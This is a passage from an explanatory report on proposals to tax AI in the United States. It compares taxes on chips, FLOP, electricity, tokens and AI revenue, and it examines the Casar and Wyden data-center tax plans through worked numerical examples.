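Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the tax rate on equipment and software between 2000 and the 2010s to faster deductions. Companies normally deduct the cost of a machine over several years, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct some or all of it in the year they buy the machine. Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002 at 30 percent of the cost, later raised it to 50 percent, and in 2017 raised it to 100 percent for purchases from 2018 to 2022. The percentage then fell by 20 points a year until the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored the full deduction.

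According to Michel, the 2025 law also allows immediate deductions for research and for factory buildings, but companies must still spread deductions for most other buildings over three to four decades. A data center operator can therefore deduct its chips immediately but not the building that houses them.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $100,000. At the corporate tax rate of 21 percent, deducting the full price saves $21,000 in tax. With bonus depreciation, the company gets the $21,000 in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4,200 a year, and at 5 percent interest those five savings would be worth about $19,100 today. Bonus depreciation is therefore worth about $1,900, or 1.9 percent of the machine's price. For the $40 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt data center, the same calculation gives about $760 million.

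A benefit of 1.9 percent barely changes the cost of using the machine, but it can lower the effective tax rate by many points because that rate is a share of profit. If investors have an average of $50,000 in the machine for five years and earn 5 percent a year, they make $12,500, and the $1,900 benefit is about 15 percent of that.

If the retailer rents its software, it can deduct the bill immediately with or without bonus depreciation, so it benefits only if the provider passes on its own tax savings. Even if the provider spent money only on equipment and passed on all its savings, the retailer would save about $1,600 on an $85,000 program, while the payroll tax adds $6,120 to the cost of the bookkeeper. In this example, the payroll tax therefore favors software over the worker more than bonus depreciation does. Brookings, which published the paper, nevertheless highlights making bonus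 depreciation less generous as a remedy, and bills in Congress would end it for data centers.

Some evidence suggests that bonus depreciation creates jobs. A 2020 study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite compared counties where businesses stood to gain a lot from the rule with counties where they stood to gain less. Investment rose by 3.3 percent more in the first group and employment by 2 percent more, while wages did not change. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that lower taxes on capital raise employment but consider them an expensive way to do so. In their model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government $162,851 per additional job, while the same money spent on lower labor taxes would have created jobs for $45,954 each.

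### Whether the tax code favors capital at all

In an article the Cato Institute (2026) also published on June 18, Michel rejects the idea that immediate deductions favor machines. Companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, so he argues that letting them deduct equipment just as quickly treats the two equally. He adds that faster deductions only postpone tax, and that Acemoglu and colleagues arrive at a rate as low as 5 percent mainly because they do not account properly for the delay.

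Michel also counts the taxes on profits. A corporation that earns $100 pays $21 in corporate tax. If it pays out the remaining $79, a shareholder in the top bracket owes up to 23.8 percent of that, or about $19. The two taxes together take about 40 percent, close to the top rate of 40.8 percent on wages. He cites estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that put average effective tax rates on investment mostly between the mid-20s and the mid-30s, and a Treasury estimate that the average federal tax on labor is 17 percent.

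The 40 percent figure applies to only some investors. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that American households and the nonprofits that serve them directly owned only 37 percent of corporate shares in 2018. Much of the rest is held in retirement accounts and funds that owe no further tax on the profits.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different profits. The 5 percent rate applies to an investment that earns only the normal return, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. Immediate deduction removes most of the corporate tax on that return, but any profit above it, which economists call rent, is taxed at the full corporate rate. The tax code can therefore tax an ordinary machine lightly and a highly profitable AI company much more heavily. Michel argues from this that Congress needs no new tax to capture the gains from AI, and his case is strong for rents. But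 a retailer choosing between a bookkeeper and a program responds to their costs, and heavy taxes on the software company's rents do not reduce the cost of employing the bookkeeper.

ITIF has made similar objections for years. In October 2020, it criticized an MIT report by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that recommended higher effective taxes on machinery and equipment, and it predicted that such taxes would significantly slow wage growth (ITIF 2020).

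### The dispute over the labor share

The argument that AI will move income from wages to capital often starts from the claim that labor's share of income has already fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues report that it fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017 in private businesses outside farming. Michel replies that labor's share is close to its long-run average of 69 percent.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Michel leaves out taxes and the income that only replaces worn-out equipment, which is called depreciation. If workers receive $57 of every $100 that the economy produces, and $17 goes to depreciation and taxes, their share of the remaining $83 is 69 percent. The choice of measure matters more with AI, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. A data center boom could lower labor's share of total income because companies spend more on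 replacing chips, without making the owners any richer.

ITIF accepts that labor's share of income has fallen but denies that the share going to productive capital, such as machinery and robots, has risen. It says the income went instead to housing, through rents and mortgage payments, and to the self-employed, whose earnings are largely pay for their own work. If ITIF is right, a tax on computing would not address the cause of the decline. But housing cannot explain all of the fall that Acemoglu and colleagues report, because their figure covers only businesses and so excludes owner-occupied homes.

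The historical record is weaker evidence than both sides suggest, because Arnold and Yang are worried about what AI will do next. ITIF's finding that labor's share has fallen by only about 0.1 percent a year over 73 years is reassuring only if AI resembles earlier technology. Yang relies largely on forecasts, such as Amodei's expectation that Anthropic will automate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within several years. When Yang went on CNBC in March, the latest unemployment rate was 4.4 percent, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

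Even if income moves to capital, the Treasury does not lose all the tax it collected on wages. If the retailer replaces the bookkeeper, the Treasury loses the tax on an $80,000 salary but collects some tax on the software company's profits and its employees' wages. The loss is largest when the money goes to investors who owe little tax, or to new equipment that the company can deduct immediately.

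### Repairing the imbalance directly

Erik Brynjolfsson points to the same imbalance in arguing for repairing the existing tax code. According to Albrecht, he says a company with 1,000 workers pays more in total taxes than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines.

A company that employs 1,000 workers at $80,000 each owes $6.12 million in payroll tax. If it replaces them with machines that cost as much as their salaries, it pays none of that tax and makes $6.12 million more in profit. It owes about $1.29 million in corporate tax on the extra profit and keeps the remaining $4.83 million. This comparison omits the payroll taxes of the company that built the machines, but automation clearly has the tax advantage.

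Albrecht calls this the sharpest point in the debate and concludes that Congress should fix the asymmetry before creating a new tax on machines. The bookkeeper example supports his conclusion. If Congress abolished the employer's payroll tax, the bookkeeper would cost $80,000 and keep the job, at least until salaries adjusted. A compute tax could save the same job by adding $1,120 to the price of the software, but it would also raise the cost of software that does work no person could do.

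Some fixes would not require a new tax. Ginn opposes Arnold's swap but would end the exemptions that states give data centers. In Texas, the sales tax exemption alone could cost about $1.6 billion by 2027.

A payroll tax cut is harder because Social Security and Medicare depend on the money. In the best reform that Acemoglu and colleagues found, the government makes up the revenue by raising the effective tax on capital from 10 percent to 26.65 percent. Albrecht would reject that increase and prefers a broad tax on consumption, which applies equally whether a person or an AI made the product. Workers would pay part of a consumption tax when they shopped, so using it to fund a payroll tax cut would leave them with less of the visible gain that Arnold wants voters to have.

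## What the tax would measure

Congress would have to choose what to measure if it taxed AI in place of wages, as Arnold and Yang want. The names of the proposals do not make this clear. The 3 percent "token tax" that Yang promotes would tax revenue, not tokens. Albrecht lists hours of chip time, processing power and data center electricity among the things a "compute tax" could cover.

Faivre and Cen divide the design of an AI tax into separate decisions: the objective, the base, who owes the tax, who sends in the money, the legal form, the rate, the exemptions and the use of the revenue. The objective limits the other choices. A tax meant to discourage an activity needs a base that the taxpayer can reduce, such as electricity use. A tax meant to share the gains from AI can apply to profits, even if it barely changes how companies behave. In both cases the tax office must be able to check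 the base against records.

### Taxing equipment or taxing its use

A tax on chips applies to a stock, meaning the equipment that exists on a given day. A tax on chip time, electricity, tokens or sales applies to a flow, meaning what goes into or comes out of that equipment over a period. A city could tax taxis in the same two ways, by charging $1,000 a year for each cab or $1 for each ride. The owner of a cab that never left the garage would owe the yearly charge but no ride charges.

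In an article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood call the choice between taxing AI services and taxing the underlying assets "the crucial distinction". They argue that a tax on services at the point of purchase lets companies keep building advanced systems, while a tax on the assets discourages investment.

A tax on the stock of chips and a tax on the services sold with them differ partly in degree, because companies buy chips to sell services. Similarly, if every cab ride costs $1 more, people take fewer rides and owners buy fewer cabs. But a stock tax is harder on a company that builds ahead of demand, since it has to pay while its chips are idle and before it has any sales.

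### Chips, chip time and electricity

To tax the chips a company owns, a tax office needs an inventory of their number, type and value on a certain date. The owners, mostly cloud companies and data center operators, already keep such a list to claim depreciation. The tax office could check it against sales records from chipmakers and importers. The owner would pay the tax whether the chips train models or run them.

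A flat tax per chip would charge as much for an old chip as for a new AI chip that does many times the work, so Congress would probably tax chips by value or by speed. A tax on value would encourage companies to write their chips down quickly or buy them from an affiliate at a low price. If the tax started at a certain speed, chipmakers would have a reason to sell chips just below it. Owners could avoid either tax by keeping their chips in another country. Phones and laptops that run small models would escape unless the law covered nearly every processor.

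Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a tax on chip time could be calculated from their invoices. The customer would owe the tax and the cloud company would collect it. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on purchases of computing covers both training and inference, but that a company with its own data centers doesn't purchase computing. Several of the largest users of AI chips, including Google and Meta, would avoid the tax. Congress could tax a company's internal use too, but that use has no price, so the tax would have to be a fixed amount per chip-hour rather than a percentage. A company could lower its tax bill by switching to faster chips that finish the same job in less time.

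Counting FLOP, or floating-point operations, avoids that problem but creates others. Invoices don't list FLOP, so someone has to estimate it from the chip's speed and the hours it worked, or from the size of the model and the number of tokens. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and an estimate from hours alone would count the waiting as work. Floating-point operations are calculations on numbers that can have decimal places. Many AI chips can also run models on whole numbers, and a tax on FLOP alone would miss those calculations.

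Electricity is the easiest of the five bases to measure because the utility already meters it and bills the data center operator. Virginia taxes data centers this way, and Thomson Reuters reports that a bill in Congress would do so nationally at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A tax on electricity covers training, inference and a company's own use, whoever owns the model. An operator could lower its tax by generating its own power behind the meter, unless the law covered that too, or by dividing one site into several that each fell below a minimum size. It could also buy more efficient chips, which would please supporters who worry about the power grid but not those who want revenue.

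The utility's meter measures all the electricity the building uses, so it cannot show how much went to AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce a page of search results counts as AI use if a developer later trains a model on the data those results generate.

### The model that halves its FLOP

Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOP partly because a FLOP tax shrinks as software improves. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If this takes 200 trillion FLOP, a tax of $2 per quintillion FLOP and a tax of 40 cents per million tokens would each come to 0.04 cents. If the developer then improves the model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with 100 trillion FLOP, the FLOP tax falls to 0.02 cents, while the token tax stays at 0.04 cents. The website still replaces as much human work as before, so they consider tokens the steadier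 measure of the work that AI displaces.

This is correct for a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price. If competition forces the developer to pass on its savings and the price falls by half, a percentage tax also falls by half. The token tax would also fall by half if a developer improved the model so that it wrote an equally good website in 500 tokens.

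### What counts as a token

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, but a token from one model is a different unit from a token from another, because each developer decides how its models divide text, using a program called a tokenizer. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, somewhat overstated the difficulty when he told Bloomberg that it is hard to say what one token is, and that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base.

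An AI company can also change the unit. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, it told customers that the new tokenizer could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that a developer measured an average of 1.325 times as many tokens on real coding material and 1.47 times as many on technical documentation. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 produced about 30 percent more tokens from the same text than its predecessor, at the same list price per token. With a fixed charge of 40 cents per million tokens, a 30 percent increase would raise the furniture retailer's tax from $2 to $2.60 a day for the same 10,000 emails.

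The same sentence also produces different numbers of tokens in different languages, so two customers could owe different amounts for the same question. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages and model families. They worry less about tokenizers, because they expect the tax to push developers toward ones that use fewer tokens and less energy. It would, but each improvement would also reduce the revenue from a fixed charge.

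Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. The investor Tunguz calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67 percent more per token than the smaller Sonnet model but used 76 percent fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 on Sonnet cost 40 cents on Opus. A customer who switched to Opus would have cut a fixed tax per token by 76 percent and a percentage tax by 60 percent.

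Hidden reasoning has a larger effect. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens without seeing them. *CoIn* (2025), a paper on auditing such bills, finds that hidden tokens often account for most of the cost. If the retailer's model added 2,000 hidden tokens to each 500-token exchange, a fixed token tax would rise from $2 to $10 a day, and the retailer's customers might notice no difference in the replies.

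A fixed charge would also have to be adjusted as prices change. Digital Today reports that Mark Cuban proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, which would cost the retailer under $2.50 a day. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process, without specifying the fraction. If the unit were a token and the fraction a tenth of a cent, the retailer would owe $5,000 a day in tax on $20 worth of tokens. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years. Another year at that rate would cut the price of the retailer's tokens from $4 to 2 cents per million, and a tax of 40 cents per million would then be 20 times the price of the tokens.

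A company could try to avoid a token tax by selling something other than tokens. Kranz, Nebergall and Hague (2026), in *AI Tokens and Sales Tax*, explain that some AI companies sell credits that customers use up according to the length of the request, the computing it takes and the length of the answer. Others charge a flat subscription. States already deal with this in their sales taxes by looking at what the customer receives, whatever the seller calls it. Congress could do the same, but it would then be taxing AI services and would no longer need to define a token.

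The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* compares token and compute taxes with the "bit tax" proposals of the 1990s, which would have charged for data sent over the internet. Bits are a poor measure of value because a film contains far more of them than an instruction to move $1 million between banks. Tokens have the same weakness, since a long joke can use more of them than a correct diagnosis.

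### Revenue from AI services

A tax on revenue, paid by the AI company, avoids most of these problems because it is measured in dollars. The company already records its sales, auditors check them, and customers keep invoices that a tax office can compare with the company's accounts. A bill that Casar introduced in August would tax the value of the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

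But much AI use brings in no AI revenue. A free chatbot has no sales to tax, and neither does a model that a social media company runs to choose which advertisements people see. Training produces no revenue until the developer sells access to the model, and a developer that never releases a model would owe no revenue tax on it.

The Cato Institute (2026) objects that a company's revenue doesn't show whether it can afford the tax. It gives the example of grocery stores, which sell hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year at profit margins of 1 to 3 percent. A company that resold AI services at a 3 percent margin would lose its whole profit to a 3 percent tax if it could not raise its prices. Supporters see an advantage in taxing revenue instead of profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on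 revenue would collect money from them now.

### Checking the numbers

Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company whose machines run the model verify the token counts. Their proposal has three stages, each of which applies only if the one before it fails.

The cloud company would keep its own log of tokens, which the tax office would compare with the developer's report. Large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether a job is training or inference. They would also have to log tokens, without exposing what customers wrote.

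If the tax office could not determine the token count from the log, it would charge a norm rate, which assumes an average number of tokens for that type of model. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the price they report. An independent commission would have to keep the averages up to date.

If that also fails, outside auditors examine how the model produces its output. The law would have to compel developers to cooperate. Irwin and colleagues treat this stage as a last resort because developers guard their models as intellectual property.

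A dishonest developer can defeat the outside check in several ways. The same text can break into tokens in more than one valid way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Tangier, Morocco", for which a provider could report seven tokens when the model had produced four. That paper is about overcharged customers. A developer avoiding tax would instead report the smaller number to the government, perhaps while billing customers for the larger one. It could also understate the amount of hidden reasoning or claim to have run a cheaper model.

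The method proposed in *CoIn* detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts in tests with a trusted outside auditor, but *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that such audits become unreliable when the provider supplies the evidence. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems and that a token tax would currently need the third. That is hard to reconcile with their rating of the token tax as "high" for ease of auditing. They also acknowledge that FLOP may be easier to audit.

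The scheme also depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer. Google, however, develops its own models and runs them in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that fills both roles, but that company would be checking its own count.

Much of the auditing of token counts may be unnecessary for the proposed tax. If the rate is 10 percent of what customers pay for tokens, the tax office can check the payments and ignore the number of tokens. Audits of the count matter mainly for a fixed charge per token and for tokens that a company uses itself or gives away.

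### Taxing AI where people use it

A token tax would apply where the customer is, which Irwin and colleagues see as its other advantage. Companies bill tokens to a user in a given country, so Greece or Argentina could tax AI use there even if the model ran elsewhere. Many governments outside the United States already tax cloud services this way, with the seller adding the tax at checkout.

The tax's main weakness would be its reliance on billing addresses. A multinational could buy tokens through a subsidiary in a country with no token tax and let its American staff use them. A foreign provider with no office or assets in the United States might not pay. The AI Daily Brief argues that a tax on providers would push American businesses toward foreign providers for this reason. Congress could make business customers pay the tax when the seller has not, as states do with use taxes. Use taxes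 work reasonably well for large companies, which keep records and face audits, but poorly for individuals.

Irwin and colleagues would also limit the tax to final consumption and exempt chatbots that one business sells to another. The furniture retailer buys tokens to run its business, so it would owe nothing unless the tax office treated its replies to customers as final consumption. The exemption would leave untaxed many of the uses that replace workers, even though that is the harm that leads them to propose the tax.

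### Open models, video games and bundled software

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the retailer ran one on a computer in its warehouse, it would buy no tokens, and no provider would count the ones it used. Taxes on tokens sold or on AI revenue would collect nothing, but a tax on chips could still raise money. Cuban would leave open-source models and personal devices untaxed to avoid holding back innovation. Casar's bill would charge the company that runs the model if it does so to cut its workforce costs, which again raises the problem of establishing why a job disappeared.

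Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, and monitoring built into the chips, to find companies that run their own models. This system would be elaborate, and their proposed exemption might excuse the businesses it caught. A modest tax would also give small companies little reason to switch to running their own models. The retailer would have to buy a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars to avoid $2 a day in tax. But a bank that spent $100 million a year on tokens would avoid $10 million in tax, and it already employs people who could run the machines.

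It is hard to tax the equipment used for AI without also taxing other work. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues note in *No Need to Reboot* (2026) that one data center often does both kinds of work, and that graphics processors, the chips that train and run many models, also render graphics. A video game service and a weather bureau that simulates the atmosphere may therefore use the same kind of chip as a chatbot. The US exempts diesel for farm machinery from fuel tax and requires it to be dyed red so that inspectors can spot it in a truck. A similar mark on a chip would not show how the chip is being used, because it can render a game one minute and run a language model the next, and only its owner's logs would show the change.

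Faivre and Cen doubt that any technical definition of AI would last, because companies would relabel their systems or make small changes to fall outside it. A bill from Sanders still uses one, defining AI services partly by whether the model's training used more than a set amount of computing power, Thomson Reuters reports. Faivre and Cen suggest instead taxing all the data center activity of any company that markets itself as selling AI. This test is easy to apply and would discourage exaggerated claims about AI. But a game studio that advertised AI characters could owe tax on every server it runs, and an investment fund would owe nothing if it replaced its analysts with AI and didn't advertise it.

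It can also be unclear which company is the developer. Plowgian and colleagues describe Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers that began as a general model and received further training on legal data. Law firms can train it again on their own files. A tax on training might apply to all three rounds of training. Faivre and Cen warn that such a tax would encourage companies to use general models unchanged, even where more training would make the models better suited to the job.

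A tax on sales is hard to apply when AI is bundled with other software. Suppose the retailer pays $100 a month for shop software that includes an AI assistant. The seller might attribute $2 of the price to the assistant and $98 to everything else. If it also sold the assistant separately for $30, the tax office could use that price, so a careful seller would stop offering it separately. The seller may not know the right figure itself. In an example from Plowgian and colleagues, an app developer pays a flat fee to build a model into a travel app, so the model's owner cannot connect its income to any one booking.

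### One day's emails under five taxes

Suppose the retailer's 10,000 daily emails occupy one chip for 2.4 hours, a tenth of the day, and the provider sells the rest of the chip's time to other customers. The work takes 1 quintillion FLOP and, with cooling, 3.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Each tax in the table is set to raise $2 from these emails, and then one condition changes at a time. An electricity tax would need a rate of about 56 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise that much. This is about 50 times Virginia's rate, which would raise only 4 cents.

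The taxes on chips, FLOP and electricity apply to machines in the United States, with electricity taxed only in data centers. The taxes on tokens and revenue apply to sales to American customers, including businesses. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a FLOP tax with a token tax, and Faivre and Cen suggest combining a tax on AI services with one on data centers. Either combination would close some of the gaps in the table, but it would raise the tax on the retailer's ordinary emails from $2 to $4 unless Congress lowered both rates or let companies credit one tax against the other.

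| | Chips owned | FLOP used | Electricity | Tokens sold | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for one day | One-tenth of a chip | 1 quintillion | 3.6 kWh | 5 million | $20 |
| Tax rate | $20 per chip per day | $2 per quintillion | 56 cents per kWh | 40 cents per million | 10 percent |
| Tax at the start | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| The model needs half the FLOP, chip time and power; prices stay the same | $1 | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
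| The provider halves its price per token | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| Each email takes 2,000 extra hidden tokens; the retailer pays a flat $20 a day | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $2 |
| The provider's chips sit idle half the time | $4 | $2 | Slightly over $2 | $2 | $2 |
| The model runs in Canada | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| The retailer runs an open-weight model on its own chip, in its warehouse | $20 | $2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

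## How the bills in Congress would levy the tax

The main proposals in Congress would mostly tax quantities that companies or utilities already record, such as sales and kilowatt-hours. None would tax chips or FLOP directly. The most developed proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, which Greg Casar introduced in the House on August 6 with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. Its official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage", but for most AI companies the tax would work as a 3 percent tax on sales.

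### Who would owe Casar's tax

H.R. 10044 would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The tax excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The furniture retailer that buys tokens to answer its email would not owe the tax, but its provider would, and could raise prices to recover the money.

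The separate rule for companies that run open-weight models to cut workforce costs could change what a large user pays. Suppose a bank uses tokens worth $100 million a year. If it buys them from a provider, the provider owes $3 million at the starting rate and probably passes on much of it. If the bank instead runs an open-weight model and cuts its staff, it has no AI sales, so it owes 2 percent of the tokens' value, or $2 million. It owes nothing if it convinces the IRS that it cut staff because of a bad year.

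### The higher of two amounts

Each year a company would calculate the tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. PRIA describes the first as 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens the company processes. The second is 3 percent of what customers pay for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. Both rates could rise with unemployment.

At the starting rates, the token amount is larger only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its sales:

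| Company | Value of tokens | AI sales | 2 percent of tokens | 3 percent of sales | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells all its tokens | $10 billion | $10 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Also runs a small free chatbot | $14 billion | $10 billion | $280 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Also runs a large free chatbot | $20 billion | $10 billion | $400 million | $300 million | $400 million |
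| Uses its model only internally | $5 billion | $0 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

The token calculation therefore matters mainly for free chatbots and for models that companies use internally, which an ordinary tax on AI revenue would not cover.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes the token base as the tokens a company sells, while Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes it as input tokens, which are the ones a model reads. PRIA's broader description is more plausible. If the base covered only tokens sold, their value would roughly equal the company's sales, and 2 percent of it would almost never exceed 3 percent of sales, which would make the 2 percent calculation pointless.

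Pricing tokens that nobody buys is the hard part of the token calculation. A company with a large free chatbot might process $20 billion worth of tokens at its list price, as in the table. If it persuaded the IRS that a buyer of that many tokens would get a 40 percent discount, the tokens' value would fall to $12 billion. The company would then owe $300 million on its sales instead of $400 million on its tokens. A model that a company never offers to outsiders has no list price. The Treasury would have to write rules for such cases, in consultation with the Commerce and Labor departments.

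Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that he would tax the higher amount to keep companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token". Such changes could seriously undermine a fixed charge per token, but they would matter much less here. If a company changed its tokenizer so that the same text made half as many tokens, each token would be worth about twice as much and the total would hardly change. The sales calculation is more useful against a company that stops selling tokens and charges a flat subscription, because the IRS can tax the subscription without counting tokens.

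### Why it resembles a sales tax

The retailer pays $20 a day for the tokens that answer its email, so its provider would owe 60 cents. The provider would owe the same amount if it answered those emails with half the computing, or if it used old chips that needed twice the electricity. If the provider doubled its price without doing any more computing, it would owe $1.20. Training would probably go untaxed unless the Treasury put a market value on the tokens a model is trained on.

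The tax in H.R. 10044 also differs from an ordinary sales tax. A shop usually adds sales tax to each receipt, while an AI company would pay this tax once a year. States also generally exempt goods that a business buys to resell, so that the tax applies only once. H.R. 10044 might tax some AI services twice, because a software company that builds an assistant on another company's model might count as selling access to that model. If the software company paid the developer $10 and charged its own customers $30, and both companies owed the tax, the developer would pay 30 cents and the software company 90 cents, for a total of 4 percent of the final price. A developer that built and sold the same assistant itself would owe only 90 cents. The Treasury could remove this advantage by crediting the software company for the tax the developer had already paid.

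The 3 percent rate matches Amodei's suggestion, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Amodei called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", though not in his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10 percent on his company's token use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes.

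### A rate that rises with unemployment

The starting rates apply while the unemployment measure U-4 is at or below 5 percent. U-4 includes everyone counted in the headline unemployment rate, plus people who have stopped looking for work because they believe no job is available. It usually runs a few tenths of a point above the headline rate, which was 4.4 percent in March. A mild recession could therefore bring in the higher rates, which the bill sets by formula.

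Many economists have argued that a tax on AI tokens, which businesses use as an input, is less efficient than higher corporate taxes. A corporate tax would let all businesses use AI to earn as much as they can, then take a share of their profits. Casar replied in the interview that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI itself "would grow as unemployment grows". Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax would raise little if Silicon Valley's predictions of mass job loss proved wrong. The rate would stay low in that case, but even a 3 percent tax could raise a lot of money if AI sales grew enormously without causing much unemployment.

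The rate would also rise when unemployment rose for reasons unrelated to AI. If a housing slump put carpenters out of work and pushed U-4 to 7 percent, AI companies would pay more. The argument for this is that the money would pay for jobs the carpenters could take, and nobody would have to prove why each of them was out of work. But the tax would make AI more expensive for businesses during a recession.

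A larger weakness is that unemployment leaves out much of the harm AI could do. If the retailer's former clerks found delivery jobs at half their old pay, U-4 would not rise. H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and temporary jobs, but the bureau's findings would not change the tax rate.

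### The jobs it would fund

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new agency, the Work Protection Administration. Casar took the idea for the agency from the New Deal, when Franklin Roosevelt's government hired millions of unemployed people. States, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits would do most of the hiring with grants from the agency, in 17 fields including child care, housing and local news.

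The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage comparable to a federal employee's, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to do the main duties, so a city could not spend its grant on software. The agency could also spend up to a fifth of the fund each year on existing training programs.

Casar called a small universal basic income "dystopic" because he thinks Americans want to contribute and keep working. He compared relying on job training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". He therefore disagrees with Yang about how to use the money, though both would start with a 3 percent tax.

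The main difficulty is that cheap AI would raise very little tax, however many people it replaces. The retailer's model does the work of 100 clerks who each earned $160 a day, but it would raise only 60 cents a day for the fund. Paying one clerk's wage would take the tax from 267 such retailers, which together would have replaced 26,700 clerks. Even if each email took ten times as many tokens, it would take 27 retailers that had replaced 2,700 clerks. Expensive software would raise more. The $85,000 program that replaces a bookkeeper would yield up to $2,550 a year, so the tax on about 31 programs could pay for one $80,000 job. Casar can fairly claim that revenue would rise as AI replaced more workers, but at the starting rates it would rise far too slowly to rehire many of them.

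His office also argues that the tax would save jobs by offsetting part of the tax break for automation. It could save the bookkeeper's job. The retailer saves $1,120 by switching to the program, and a 3 percent tax on the program's full price would add $2,550 if the seller passed it on. But if only $20,000 of the price were for access to a foundation model and the rest for ordinary software, the tax would add $600 and the retailer would still switch.

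The House sent the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee. Ro Khanna of California became the bill's fourth Democratic sponsor on August 20. PRIA lists no votes on it. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, like any other pending bill, and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

### Wyden's tax on data center operators

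On the day Casar introduced his bill, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released his plan, the committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). It would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers in the United States, at a "low single-digit rate". Gross receipts are everything a company takes in before it subtracts its costs. The plan would also deny new data centers three existing tax advantages, including bonus depreciation.

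Companies that run AI in their own data centers, such as Google, may have no receipts from those data centers to tax. Wyden's staff therefore proposes a minimum taxable amount, equal to part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, plus a year's rent, wages and electricity, plus a markup for profit. The company would owe tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

Suppose the owner of a one-gigawatt data center has $40 billion of equipment that it replaces every five years, or $8 billion a year, and spends another $1 billion a year on everything else. With a 10 percent markup, the minimum would be $9.9 billion, and a 2 percent tax would be $198 million.

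This minimum makes Wyden's plan closer to a tax on computing than Casar's is. The company would pay for capacity it used to train models or left idle, even if it sold nothing. But the plan would tax computing of every kind, including video streaming and online storage, whether or not the machines run AI.

The staff suggest applying the minimum only to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets and to any data center that does more than half its work for a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. They would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house computer departments, and small local operators that do not sell to the biggest cloud companies. All but the largest companies would also get a reduction for equipment they installed before 2024. If a fifth of the assets in a data center were that old, the tax on it would fall by a fifth.

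The staff propose to tax data centers in space when they serve American customers. They have not decided how to treat data centers in other countries, and their paper says only that these need "further consideration".

*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson 2026), a Tax Foundation analysis, makes the same objection to taxing revenue as the Cato Institute. An operator that keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit would lose 40 percent of its profit to a 4 percent tax. The objection is strong for companies that rent out servers at thin margins, but weaker for the most profitable cloud companies, which Wyden mainly wants to tax. An operator with a 30 percent margin would lose about 13 percent of its profit to the same tax.

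Wyden accepted comments until August 31 and planned to release draft legal text in the fall. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote on the last day to praise the proposal.

### Salinas's and Warner's bills

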